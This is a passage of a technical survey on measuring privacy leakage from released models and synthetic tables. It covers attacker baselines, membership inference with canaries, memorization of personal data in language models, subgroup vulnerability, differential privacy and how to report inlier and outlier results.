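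Their solution, Narcissus resiliency, makes each attacker their own baseline. Let S be the real dataset, M(S) the release, and z the attacker's reconstruction. T is a fresh dataset from the same distribution, which played no part in the release. The relation R equals 1 when z is a valid reconstruction of something in the dataset. The release is resilient if, for every attacker,

$$\Pr[R(S,z)=1]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(T,z)=1]+\delta.$$

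An attacker who answers "Mona Lisa" succeeds on both S and T, so the success is no evidence of a leak. Producing a particular citizen's photograph is evidence, because that guess succeeds on S and almost never on T. Golob and colleagues describe their memorization gap as an empirical stand-in for Narcissus resiliency, but the gap changes the person under attack, while Narcissus resiliency keeps the guess and changes the dataset. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) also measures attackers against their own baselines, and derives substantially tighter limits for differentially private releases.

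Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, applied a similar test to images. Their false-positive rate is the chance that a reconstruction made from one model matches, by coincidence, some image in an unrelated dataset from the same population. Without this baseline, a large dataset can make a useless attack look successful. Suppose an attacker who has learned nothing always submits the same picture, and that picture is close enough to 5% of all images to count as a match. The chance that it matches at least one of N training images is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 40% for ten images, 87% for forty and 99% for a hundred.

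The attacker knows the population and the training procedure but none of the training images. The target networks were trained first on a large public dataset and then on 10 to 40 private images.

| Private images | Matches in the real training set | Matches in an unrelated set | Real matches when coincidences are held to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 63.6% | 1.8% | 43.1% |
| 40 digits | 37.4% | 9.8% | 5.2% |
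| 10 faces | 44.1% | 0.3% | 38.5% |
| 40 faces | 34.1% | 10.2% | 4.3% |

When the training set of faces grew from 10 to 40 images, the plain success rate fell by less than a quarter, but the success rate at a fixed 1% rate of coincidental matches fell by almost nine-tenths. A blurred average face will tend to match somebody in any large set, so coincidental matches should be most common for typical records. A close match to an outlier is much harder to produce by luck.

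Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, argue that a fresh dataset is not enough, because the attacker may already know too much about the population. In their example, each record is a string of random bits, and the release gives only whether the two bits in each successive pair differ. A pair that differs could be 01 or 10, so nobody can guess noticeably more than half of a record's bits from the release alone. But an attacker with a long list of candidates that includes the real records can pick them out, since a wrong 40-bit candidate has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given row. The attacker then has complete records, but they were already on the list before the release.

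Kaplan and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker only partly knows the population, and count a reconstruction only if the attacker knew little about the record beforehand. By that standard, the worst-case attack of Levi and Dagan, which runs a membership test on a million candidates, looks more like membership inference than reconstruction. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately leave some harms out of their definition. A release can satisfy it and still disclose sensitive facts about a person, as long as it does not let an attacker rebuild large parts of a record.

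### Email addresses that a language model never saw

Held-out records can change how we interpret the results of an attack on a language model. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models had trained on a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could check what each one had seen. They prompted the models in 32 languages with the text that preceded an email address or phone number, or with just the owner's name.

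The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers correctly from the preceding text. Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt by dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two shared by the length of the answer. For phone numbers, this overlap averaged 0.85 among successes and 0.18 among failures. Many successes came from prompts that contained a fax number or extension one or two digits different from the answer. When the prompt gave only a name, about 80% of the recovered email addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly in a common format built from that name.

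When the test was repeated on 16,826 records that were not in the training data, the hit rates almost matched those for training records at every level of overlap. The models were mostly generating likely addresses, and anyone counting only correct answers would have mistaken the correct guesses for leaked training data.

The outlier here is an address that does not follow from its owner's name. Its baseline is close to zero, so even a few correct answers would be strong evidence of memorization. The models gave almost none, but they are fairly small, and the study did not cover fine-tuning on private data, where each record can have much more influence.

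### People whose records were never used

Golob and colleagues also give the main objection to subtracting baselines, which is that a correct inference harms a person whether or not their record was in the data. If an insurer uses the warfarin model to work out that Anna probably has a particular genotype, the harm to her is the same whether or not the hospital trained on her row. The raw success rate measures that exposure, and an evaluator can compute it without a held-out sample. The baseline matters for deciding what caused the exposure and what would reduce it.

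| Question | Figure that answers it |
|---|---|
| How close does the attacker get to this person? | The attack's error or success rate, with nothing subtracted |
| How much did publication add? | The gain over a predictor fitted without the release |
| How much did having one's record in the data add? | The memorization gap |
| Could the match be a coincidence? | The match rate on a fresh dataset |
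| How much could the strongest attacker add? | The reconstruction robustness limit minus the baseline |

The attack scores 72.9 on people outside the Adult sample if the publisher uses the diffusion model and 72.1 if it uses Synthpop, so the choice barely matters to them. To find out whether publication caused this exposure, the publisher would have to fit a predictor to other census data. If the predictor also scored 72, the release gave the attacker no new information about these people. If it scored 55, publication added 17 points, none of which the memorization gap would include.

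Leaving one's record out of the data avoids only the part of the risk that the memorization gap measures, and differential privacy bounds that same part. To protect people outside the data, a publisher has to release less about the population, which also makes the data less useful.

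## Averages, group means and the most exposed record

Even after subtracting a baseline, an evaluator still has to choose which records to average over. Suppose a published model improves an attacker's guesses of patients' weights by 0.1 kg on average. It could have improved the guess for every patient by 0.1 kg, or improved it by 10 kg for one patient in a hundred and not at all for the rest. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that such averages are poor measures of privacy, because a person whose record leaks is not helped by other people's records being safe.

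Their extreme example is a useless defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person, say Anna, is in the training data, and 0 otherwise. An attacker is always right about Anna and learns nothing about anyone else. Researchers usually score such an attack by its true positive rate (the share of training records it correctly flags as members) and its false positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly flags). For a test on |D| records, half of them members,

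$$\text{true positive rate}\le\text{false positive rate}+\frac{1}{|D|}.$$

If Anna is a member, the attacker correctly flags one of |D|/2 members, a rate of 2/|D|. If she isn't, the rate is 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the bound is the average of these rates.

| Records in the test | Attacker's success on Anna | Largest average excess of true over false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1% |
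| 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 0.002% |

Adding 49,000 safe records to a test of 1,000 makes the average leak 50 times smaller, but Anna's exposure stays the same.

### The most exposed photograph in CIFAR-10

Exposure is also very uneven in ordinary models. Aerni and colleagues analyzed 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. They used 64 of the networks as shadow models and attacked the other 19,936 with LiRA, a strong membership inference attack. For each photograph, LiRA fits one bell curve to the scores of the shadow models trained on it and another to the scores of those trained without it, then calculates which curve better explains the target's score.

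They measured success in two ways, both with a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. First, they set one threshold for all photographs and counted the share of members that the attack identified, which was 4% on average. Second, they set a separate threshold for each photograph and measured how often the attack recognized it across all the networks trained on it. This rate was 99.9% for the most exposed photograph. Because the two measures use different thresholds, the 4% is not exactly the mean of the individual rates.

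The individual rates fell steeply after the first few photographs. The most exposed photographs included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

### Canaries

Few evaluators can train 20,000 networks. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% for a single record takes thousands of training runs, because the attack should make only one mistake per thousand models. Aerni and colleagues reduce the cost with canaries, records planted in the training data to stand in for the most exposed ones:

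1. Choose 500 canaries, such as photographs with random wrong labels.
2. Train 64 models, and include each canary in a random half of them. Keep the other 49,500 training photographs the same throughout.
3. Attack every canary in every model, using the other 63 models as shadow models.
4. Calculate the true and false positive rates over these 32,000 guesses, ignoring all other records.

About 16,000 of the guesses concern absent canaries, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 16 mistakes, enough to measure. In the test on undefended networks, the results for mislabelled canaries closely matched those for the most exposed real photograph.

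The canaries must not make one another typical. If the evaluator plants 500 photographs of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land, and each photograph becomes less exposed. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they follow no pattern the model could learn.

Aerni and colleagues then tested five defences that offer no formal guarantee, tuning those with adjustable privacy settings to keep at least 88% accuracy. The table includes two variants of self-supervised learning. The last two columns give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

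| Defence | How it is meant to protect records | Test accuracy | Ordinary records, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomizes the confidence scores it returns | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training error from falling too low | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Learns each answer from models that never saw that record | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
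| Self-supervised, SimCLR | Learns most of the network without labels | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | As above | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | Trains the released model on synthetic images only | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD with little noise | Limits and blurs each record's gradient | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| No defence | | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

DFKD had the lowest rate of the five defences on ordinary records and the second highest on canaries. For RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, the attack was the same in both columns, so the whole increase comes from the choice of records. For MoCo, much of the increase comes from a better attack. Reading the network's internal features instead of its final outputs raised the rate on ordinary records from 2.0% to 23.6%, and using unusual images as canaries raised it to 65.0%.

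The best canary depends on the defence. Wrong labels barely affect a self-supervised network, which learns its features without labels, so Aerni and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as canaries for that defence. SELENA protects a mislabelled photograph from direct leakage, but a near copy of it in the training data can pass on the wrong label. The attack identified 13.8% of members with mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% with near copies added.

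The DP-SGD network was trained with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless (ε above 3,000), yet it leaked far less than the five defences. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned DP-SGD to reach 91.8% accuracy, which raised the rate on canaries to 63.2%, higher than SELENA's.

### What carries over to reconstruction

Aerni and colleagues tested only membership inference, and only on CIFAR-10, but averaging over many records hides a few exposed ones in reconstruction too. Suppose an attacker without the model would guess 1,000 patients' weights with an average error of 10 kg, and the model reveals ten patients' exact weights and nothing about the others. The mean error falls from 10 kg to 9.9 kg. With 9,000 more patients about whom the model reveals nothing, it would be 9.99 kg. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) describes the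 same problem in attribute inference, where an attack can perform poorly over a whole dataset but well on certain groups within it.

The list of exposed records is less likely to carry over to reconstruction attacks, because memorizing a wrong label is different from storing the image. High leverage can also make a patient's record easier to detect in the training data but harder to reconstruct.

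Canaries for reconstruction therefore need contents that the attacker cannot guess. A hospital could plant invented patients with genotypes drawn at random from three variants, include each one in half of its training runs, and count how often the attacker names the right variant. Chance alone would give one in three, and any excess would measure leakage. The invented patients would also have to resemble the most exposed real ones in their other fields, and choosing the values for those fields requires some knowledge of how the attack works.

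### Why an outlier mean can still mislead

Splitting the records into inliers and outliers reduces dilution but does not remove it. Suppose a table of 10,000 patients has 1,000 outliers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of recovering each of 20 outliers and a 5% chance for each of the other 980. The outlier mean is 6.8%. If the hospital widens its definition of an outlier to include another 1,000 patients, each with a 4% chance of being recovered, the mean falls to 5.4%.

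When Aerni and colleagues pooled the 500 most exposed photographs in CIFAR-10, the attack's rate was 63%, compared with 99.9% for the single most exposed one. They had selected these photographs by measured exposure, and the group made up only 1% of the data. An outlier group defined by unusual features would usually be larger and include many safe records. It would also leave ordinary-looking photographs with wrong labels among the inliers.

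Averages can also hide differences between demographic groups. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, measured vulnerability to an attack as twice the attack's success rate minus one, so that random guessing scores 0. They trained 200 small neural networks with eight hidden units on random halves of the Adult census data. Overall vulnerability was only 0.4%, but it differed significantly between racial groups, including between smaller groups such as Asian-Pacific Islanders and larger ones. Kulynych and colleagues warn of "privacy-washing", in which a company uses a reassuring overall figure to hide the exposure of a minority. They expect regulators to find it harder to dismiss a leak that affects a minority group than one that affects a few scattered individuals.

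Small groups can also produce false alarms. One common attack uses the errors of both members and non-members to pick the threshold that best separates them. Suppose a group has one member and one non-member, and the model ignores its training data. Half the time, the member has the lower error and the threshold separates the two perfectly. Otherwise, the best threshold gets one of them right. Average accuracy is 75%, so the measured vulnerability is 50% although nothing leaked. Kulynych and colleagues tested this attack on a model that ignored its data and measured a vulnerability of about 4% in a group of 50. They recommend running any attack on such a model first, since a sound method should give zero on average.

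*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that minority subgroups leaked more in every dataset it examined. It also found that differential privacy lowered the risk but could make models much less useful for the groups that needed protection most.

### Quantiles, curves and single records

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide | Cost beyond one attack on every record |
|---|---|---|---|
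| Mean over all records | The expected error for a random person | Any small exposed group | None |
| Inlier and outlier means | Whether unusual records do worse as a group | A few exposed records in either group | An outlier score for each record |
| Low error quantiles, such as the 1st percentile | How close the attacker gets to the best-recovered records | Exposure rarer than the chosen quantile | None |
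| Full sorted error curve | The whole range of errors | Which low errors are luck | None |
| Each record's risk over many runs | Who is exposed | Little, if there are enough runs | Hundreds or thousands of training runs |
| Single worst record | The most that any one person stands to lose | How many others are exposed | Thousands of training runs, or about 64 with canaries |

Suppose the attacker's errors for ten patients are 0.5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 27.5 kg. The lowest quantile shows that the attacker recovered one patient's weight almost exactly, but the mean (10 kg) and the median (9 kg) do not. High quantiles, such as the 95th percentile, describe the attacker's worst guesses, so they don't measure exposure.

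A sorted curve still needs a baseline, since guessing the average weight for everyone also produces some errors near zero. Plotting the baseline's sorted errors beside the attack's shows whether the attack has more low errors than the baseline. It does not show which low errors are luck, because in a single run, a record that the attacker recovers every time looks the same as one that the attacker happened to guess.

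Repeated training can distinguish high-risk records from those exposed by chance, but the highest estimated risk is unreliable when there are few runs. Suppose 1,000 records each have a true risk of 10%, and the evaluator estimates each risk from 20 runs. About nine times out of ten, the highest estimate will be 35% or more. Choosing the worst record with one set of runs and measuring its risk with another avoids this overestimate. For linear models with added noise, Fisher information loss can be calculated for each record from a single fit.

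The most exposed record also depends on the attack, for trained models as well as synthetic tables (*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, 2025). Removing that record can expose others in its place, which is called the privacy onion effect.

### The case against worst-case figures

Some researchers think that worst-case figures exaggerate the danger. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, points out that random sequences planted as canaries in a model's training text are likely to be outliers, which makes the evaluation pessimistic. He also argues that membership is often deniable. A training record that matches a neighbour's age, job and postcode may belong to somebody else with the same details, unless the data cover the whole population. Strong attacks need many shadow models, and a real attacker has no original data to check a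 reconstruction against. Differential privacy can lower accuracy by ten points or more, so he thinks it is often unnecessary.

A referendum is the best case for assuming a less informed attacker. An adversary who knows every vote except one can subtract the known votes from the published total and learn the last one, so the exact result is a complete breach under a worst-case analysis. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) considers an attacker who does not know 1% of the votes, or 100,000 of them. If each unknown vote is equally likely to be yes or no, the number of yes votes among them has a standard deviation of about 158. One person's vote changes the total by one, so the exact result reveals almost nothing about that vote to this attacker.

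This argument works for a sum because the unknown votes hide the target's vote, but it does not work for every trained model. In the experiment with 20,000 networks, the attacker did not know which half of the photographs each network had trained on, and still recognized the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. That photograph was a real CIFAR-10 image, so the result does not depend on planted canaries. Deniability also protects typical people better than outliers, because many people may share a typical person's details and perhaps nobody shares an outlier's. Domingo-Ferrer himself notes that rare combinations of values are more sensitive and more interesting to an attacker.

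Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, object that weaker definitions depend on guesses about what attackers know, and later events can prove those guesses wrong. If an employer learns that two employees have expensive medical conditions, the count identifies nobody until the employer learns that it was one before a particular person joined. In their outlier example, the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees with COVID-19 is over a billion dollars, so the company's founder is probably among them. Noise scaled to typical differences in wealth would not hide his presence.

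The two sides partly answer different questions. An average over realistic attackers estimates the total harm a release is likely to cause. Promising every patient that their record is safe requires evidence about the most exposed records, which an average doesn't provide, however realistic the attackers.

### One guarantee, unequal risks

Differential privacy sets a limit that applies to every record in every possible dataset. Kulynych and colleagues show that it limits the vulnerability of every subgroup to e^ε − 1. This bound is about 10% at ε = 0.1, but above ε = 0.7 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. In their experiments with simulated data, training with ε up to 10 left no detectable difference between groups, but accuracy fell by 5 to 45 percentage points.

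The guarantee is a ceiling, and most records are well below it. Everyone gets the same noise, but some records move the result further than others. *Per-instance* differential privacy calculates the limit for one record in one particular dataset. For a release with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ,

$$\varepsilon_i\le\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

where αᵢ is how far the result would move if record i were absent, and δ is the small extra allowance. If the hospital sets the noise so that a record with the largest permitted influence has a limit of 1, a record with a fifth of that influence has a limit of 0.2.

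### Giving outliers less weight

Asiaee and colleagues use this formula to protect unusual people in synthetic tables. Their method, risk-equalized synthesis, works in four steps:

1. Spend a tenth of the privacy budget ε on a noisy outlier score for every record.
2. Give each record a weight. Records with scores below the 90th percentile keep a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks exponentially above it.
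3. Multiply each record's contribution to the table's statistics by its weight, and add noise.
4. Generate synthetic rows from the noisy statistics.

Suppose ε is 1 and a patient's score is 2 above the cut-off. With a moderate setting, the patient's weight is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The patient's limit is then about 0.43, with 0.1 from the scoring step and 0.37 × 0.9 from the statistics. The noise does not change, because most patients still have full weight.

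Asiaee and colleagues tested the method with a membership attack on four datasets. The table gives the attack's advantage on the most unusual 10% of records (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Dataset | Equal weights, ε = 1 | Risk-equalized, ε = 1 | Equal weights, ε = 4 | Risk-equalized, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with planted outliers | 0.708 | 0.690 | 0.760 | 0.728 |
| Breast cancer | 0.568 | 0.559 | 0.574 | 0.558 |
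| Adult | 0.650 | 0.664 | 0.618 | 0.614 |
| German credit | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.965 | 0.961 |

The method's clearest gains were on the simulated data, where assigning the same weights to random records helped less (0.752 at ε = 4). On the real datasets, the differences were small, and at ε = 1 the method left outliers in Adult slightly more exposed. It also reduced predictive performance at ε = 1, where a model trained on the synthetic breast cancer data scored an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.91 with equal weights.

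The attack's advantage over all records together was below 0.07 in every test, but it was at least 0.55 on outliers and similarly high on records in the middle of the ranking. Asiaee and colleagues do not explain this gap. They report absolute values, so an attack that ranked members above non-members in some groups and below them in others could score highly in each group and near zero overall. Until the gap is explained, differences of 0.01 to 0.03 are weak evidence that the method protects outliers in practice, even though its formal limits for them are tighter.

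Smaller weights also make the synthetic table less accurate for unusual people, who may belong to minorities that researchers most need to study. Asiaee and colleagues therefore treat the strength of the weighting as a policy choice, and recommend publishing both the privacy results and how useful the data are for each subgroup.

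## Splitting errors into inlier and outlier groups

Separating typical from unusual records can reveal a leak that an overall average hides, but it can also create a gap between the groups where no leak exists. Most advice on avoiding this comes from audits of synthetic tables. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten recommendations that a panel of privacy experts agreed on over three rounds of voting. None of them covers how to split reconstruction errors into inliers and outliers, so an evaluator has to extend rules written for similar problems.

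### Choosing the groups before the attack

The most damaging mistake is to define outliers by how well the attack did on them. Suppose a release leaks nothing, and an attack recovers 50 of 1,000 records by luck. If the evaluator calls the 100 best-recovered records outliers, all 50 fall into that group, so the outlier recovery rate is 50% and the inlier rate is 0%. The same problem affects mean errors. If chance alone spreads the errors evenly between 0 and 10 kg, the 100 records with the smallest errors have a mean error of 0.5 kg, and the other 900 have a mean of 5.5 kg.

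A milder form of the mistake is harder to spot. An evaluator might try 20 outlier scores, none related to exposure, and report the one with the largest gap between outliers and inliers. Each score puts about 5 of the 50 lucky hits into its outlier group of 100, give or take 2. The score with the largest gap puts about 9 there on average, so the evaluator would report hit rates of 9% for outliers and 4.6% for inliers. Trying several thresholds and reporting the one with the largest gap has a similar effect.

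Evaluators can still select records by measured exposure if they measure the selected records on separate training runs, as with the single worst record. They should call this group "most exposed" rather than "outliers" because its members may have ordinary features.

In *AuditLock*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) describe a way for a data holder to show that it made its choices before seeing the audit data. Before opening a protected audit sample, the data holder writes down the intended use of the synthetic table, the candidate tables, every analysis, a tolerance for each analysis and the schedule, then computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Each subgroup counts as a separate analysis with its own sample size, tolerance and error bound. The hash proves the order of events only if the data holder publishes it before opening the sample, and Opoku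 and Banahene disclose that they publicly timestamped theirs only after the audits.

Their audits test a table's usefulness rather than its leakage, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. A plan for a reconstruction attack would specify the outlier score and its settings, the share of records above the threshold, the attack, how small an error counts as a recovery, and the baseline.

The plan must also include outlier scores for the held-out records. Under the binned score, a value that occurs once among 1,000 training records has a share of 1 in 1,000. If the only person with that value is held out, the share is zero, so the same person looks more unusual. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring all the records together, then dividing them at random into training and held-out sets. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues,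 2026) similarly ranks records for unusualness over the whole collection before drawing any training set from it.

### Public fields, all fields or a trained model

The same gap means different things under different outlier scores, so an evaluator should state what the score uses.

| Basis of the score | What a gap between the groups means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public fields only | People who look unusual to an outsider are more exposed | It depends on a guess about what outsiders know |
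| All fields | Unusual records are more exposed | It includes the hidden values that the attacker is trying to guess, and rare values are harder to guess |
| A trained model's errors | Records that are hard to predict are more exposed | The attacked model may have memorized a strange record and therefore predict it well |

For scores based on a model's errors, the evaluator can use models that never trained on the record in question.

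The choice of public fields matters because attackers know different things. Golob and colleagues gave a random forest six known fields about each person in the Adult census data. Averaged over all release methods, it scored 24.2 with demographic fields and 27.8 with behavioural ones, such as type of work and hours. On a diabetes survey with ten known fields, it instead scored higher with demographic fields (33.6) than with behavioural ones (29.6). They call auditing without knowing which fields the attacker has an open problem. Given these results, repeating the split with a second plausible set of fields is a sensible precaution, though they do not propose it themselves.

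Pilgram and colleagues advise against calculating risk only on a pre-selected set of "vulnerable" records. A person with rare public fields may still be hard to attack if their hidden values are common or have little to do with the public ones. Results for synthetic text support this advice. Sun and colleagues found that a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the measured vulnerability under differential privacy, but no attribute of a record predicted whether it was in that tenth. The most vulnerable records also changed from one generator to another. An evaluator who uses an outlier score should therefore still attack every record, publish the results for both groups, and show how errors vary within each group.

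### How many records to call outliers

No formula gives the right threshold, so the evaluator should name a main one in the plan and repeat the analysis with others, such as the top 5%, 10% and 20%. A larger outlier group gives more precise results but includes more safe records. The evaluator can also divide the records into ten equal bands by outlier score and report results for each band. Asiaee and colleagues do this and compare the top band with the middle one. They form the bands by nearest-neighbour distance, whereas their defence uses the binned score to decide which records to protect. Using a separate score helps show whether a defence protects unusual records in general or only those that its own score selects.

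In *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*, Tapre (2026) calculated how many records a group needs for an automatic check that blocks unsafe releases. The check uses membership inference with a false positive rate of 1% and tolerates a leak of 5%. If a group leaks exactly that much, the attack flags each member with a probability of 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.95%. The chance that it flags nobody among n members is 0.9405ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 49 members. A smaller group leaking at the limit therefore has more than a 5% chance of having no members flagged.

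Showing that a group is safe takes more records than detecting a leak. A group that leaks nothing needs 152 members to pass Tapre's check 95% of the time. Tapre advises reporting a group with fewer than the minimum of 49 members as "not assessed", never as passed.

Reconstruction attacks often succeed on held-out people too, which raises the numbers further. With equal numbers of training and held-out records, Tapre's planning formula becomes

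$$n\ge \frac{2p}{1-p}\left(\frac{2\times1.645}{t}\right)^2,$$

where n is the number of records in each set, p is the success rate on held-out records and t is the tolerance. For attribute inference with a held-out rate of 38%, a tolerance of 5% requires about 5,300 records in each set. If the attack recovers only 5% of held-out outliers, the requirement is about 456. A hospital with 100 outliers can therefore detect a large leak but cannot rule out a small one.

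### A worked report

Before training a model, a hospital scores 2,000 patient records by how unusual their public fields are and labels the top 10% outliers. It trains the model on half of the records and holds out the other half, with 100 outliers and 900 inliers in each. Each field ranges from 0 to 1, and a guess counts as a recovery if its average error per field is at most 0.05. The attack recovers 48 of the 1,000 training records, an overall rate of 4.8%.

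| Group | Training records recovered | Held-out records recovered | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 30 of 100 (30.0%) | 5 of 100 (5.0%) | 25.0 points (14.8 to 35.0) |
| Inliers | 18 of 900 (2.0%) | 16 of 900 (1.8%) | 0.2 points (−1.1 to 1.5) |
| All | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 2.7 points (1.1 to 4.4) |

The intervals start from a formula for a single rate, the Wilson score interval, which *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022) recommends for attack results. If an attack recovers k of n records, the interval is

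$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}},$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the training outliers, it runs from 21.9% to 39.6%, and for the held-out outliers from 2.2% to 11.2%. The training rate could thus be 8.1 points lower than measured and the held-out rate 6.2 points higher. It is unlikely that both are off by that much at once, so the hospital combines the two as √(8.1² + 6.2²) = 10.2. The lower end of the interval for the gain is 25.0 − 10.2 = 14.8 points. The upper end uses the distances in the other direction, √(9.6² + 2.8²) = 10.0, and is 35.0 points.

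The overall gain is the average of the two group gains, weighted by group size: 0.1 × 25.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.7 points. A hospital that accepted any overall gain below 5 points would release this model, even though a quarter of its outliers are exposed because their records were in the data.

Tapre planted a leak to show this effect. One test release contained every training record from a class that made up 3% of a bank's customer data, and no other training records. A distance-based attack found all 741 of them, but the leak rate over the whole table was only about 3%. With a 5% tolerance, the pooled version of that attack passed the release on all five test splits of two datasets. Tapre also made a more realistic release from real rows for the common class and blends of training records for the rare class, as some publishers do to balance a table. This release exposed about 16% of the rare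 class and passed the pooled check at every tolerance.

The recovery rates depend on the cut-off of 0.05, so the hospital also publishes how the errors are distributed.

| Group | 5th percentile of error | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers, training | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Outliers, held out | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Inliers, training | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Inliers, held out | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

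The training and held-out inliers have the same errors across the whole distribution. Among the outliers, the difference between training and held-out errors is largest at the low end, where the attacker recovers some people's records almost exactly. The 5th percentile for outliers depends on only about five records, so it is much less certain than the one for inliers.

Repeating the analysis at the other thresholds in the plan shows where the leak lies.

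| Share of records called outliers | Training outliers recovered | Held-out outliers recovered | Gain | Extra training outliers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 of 50 (44.0%) | 3 of 50 (6.0%) | 38.0 points | 19 |
| 10% | 30 of 100 (30.0%) | 5 of 100 (5.0%) | 25.0 points | 25 |
| 20% | 33 of 200 (16.5%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 12.5 points | 25 |

When the outlier group grows from 10% to 20%, the gain halves but the number of extra recoveries stays at 25. Nearly all the detectable leakage is therefore among the most unusual 10%, and a hospital that published only the 20% figure would make those patients look half as exposed as they are.

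The data support this summary:

> The attack recovered 30% of training outliers (the 10% of patients with the most unusual public fields) and 5% of held-out outliers, a gain of 25 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 35). It recovered 2.0% of training inliers and 1.8% of held-out inliers, a gain of 0.2 points (−1.1 to 1.5), which is indistinguishable from zero.

They do not support the claim that inliers are safe. The upper end of the interval, 1.5 points, would mean that about 14 of the 900 inliers were recovered because their records were in the training data. For audits that find nothing, Tapre recommends a similarly limited statement that these attacks found no leak above the stated tolerance in groups of at least the stated size. An audit based on attacks cannot show that no real person is exposed.

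The intervals also account only for random variation in which patients the hospital had. Retraining with different random starting values could change the results. Pilgram and colleagues recommend reporting results for a single synthetic table and for several tables from the same generator, with the variation between them. The equivalent for a model would be to repeat the training and the attack several times.

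### Matching the baseline to the group

Each group needs its own held-out records that resemble the training records in that group. In Tapre's bank data, the rare class made up 3% of the training records but 11.7% of the held-out ones. Tapre made 50 clean releases using real records unconnected with the training set, so they could not leak anything about it. The pooled attack still raised a false alarm on 32% of them, mainly because the training and held-out sets contained different mixtures of people. When Tapre compared the two sets within each class, the false alarm rate was about 5%.

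The attack and the definition of a recovery should be the same for every group. Sun and colleagues drew target records from pools of outliers, records with rare labels, and random records. For each pool, the attack took its reference data from the records outside that pool, so its scores for different pools were not comparable. They therefore ran another test that compared outliers and random records against the same set of non-members. For reconstruction, this seems to mean that an evaluator should use one attack and one tolerance for all groups, then subtract each group's own held-out rate.

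### When the measures disagree

In the hospital's results, the median error is 0.18 for training outliers and 0.24 for held-out outliers, so outliers are reconstructed more accurately when they were in the training data. Absolute error again makes the training outliers look safer than they are, because the median for training inliers is lower, at 0.12.

Differences and ratios can also rank releases in opposite orders. The percentages below are gains, so they already exclude what the attacker could have guessed.

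| Release | Gain on inliers | Gain on outliers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.3 points | 4.0 |
| B | 40 points | 60 points | 20 points | 1.5 |

Release A leaks more unevenly, but release B exposes far more outliers, about 600 in 1,000 compared with about four in 1,000 for A. The ratio compares the leak between the two groups but doesn't measure its size.

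A ratio also becomes unstable when the inlier figure is close to zero. The hospital's attack recovered 30% of outliers and 2% of inliers, a ratio of 15. Part of that ratio comes from the population, because held-out outliers were already 2.8 times as easy to recover as held-out inliers. Dividing the outlier gain by the inlier gain, which seems to correct for this, gives 25.0 / 0.22, or about 112. That ratio would be 225 if the attack had recovered 17 training inliers instead of 18, and undefined if it had recovered 16. Extending Golob and colleagues' advice about near-zero scores slightly, an evaluator can publish the difference with its interval and give a ratio only if the inlier gain is clearly above zero.

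High baselines cause the opposite problem, because an attacker who can already guess a group's values 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* therefore divides the gain by one minus the held-out rate. By that measure, raising success on inliers from 90% to 98% counts for more than raising it on outliers from 20% to 60%. Publishing both raw rates lets readers calculate either measure.

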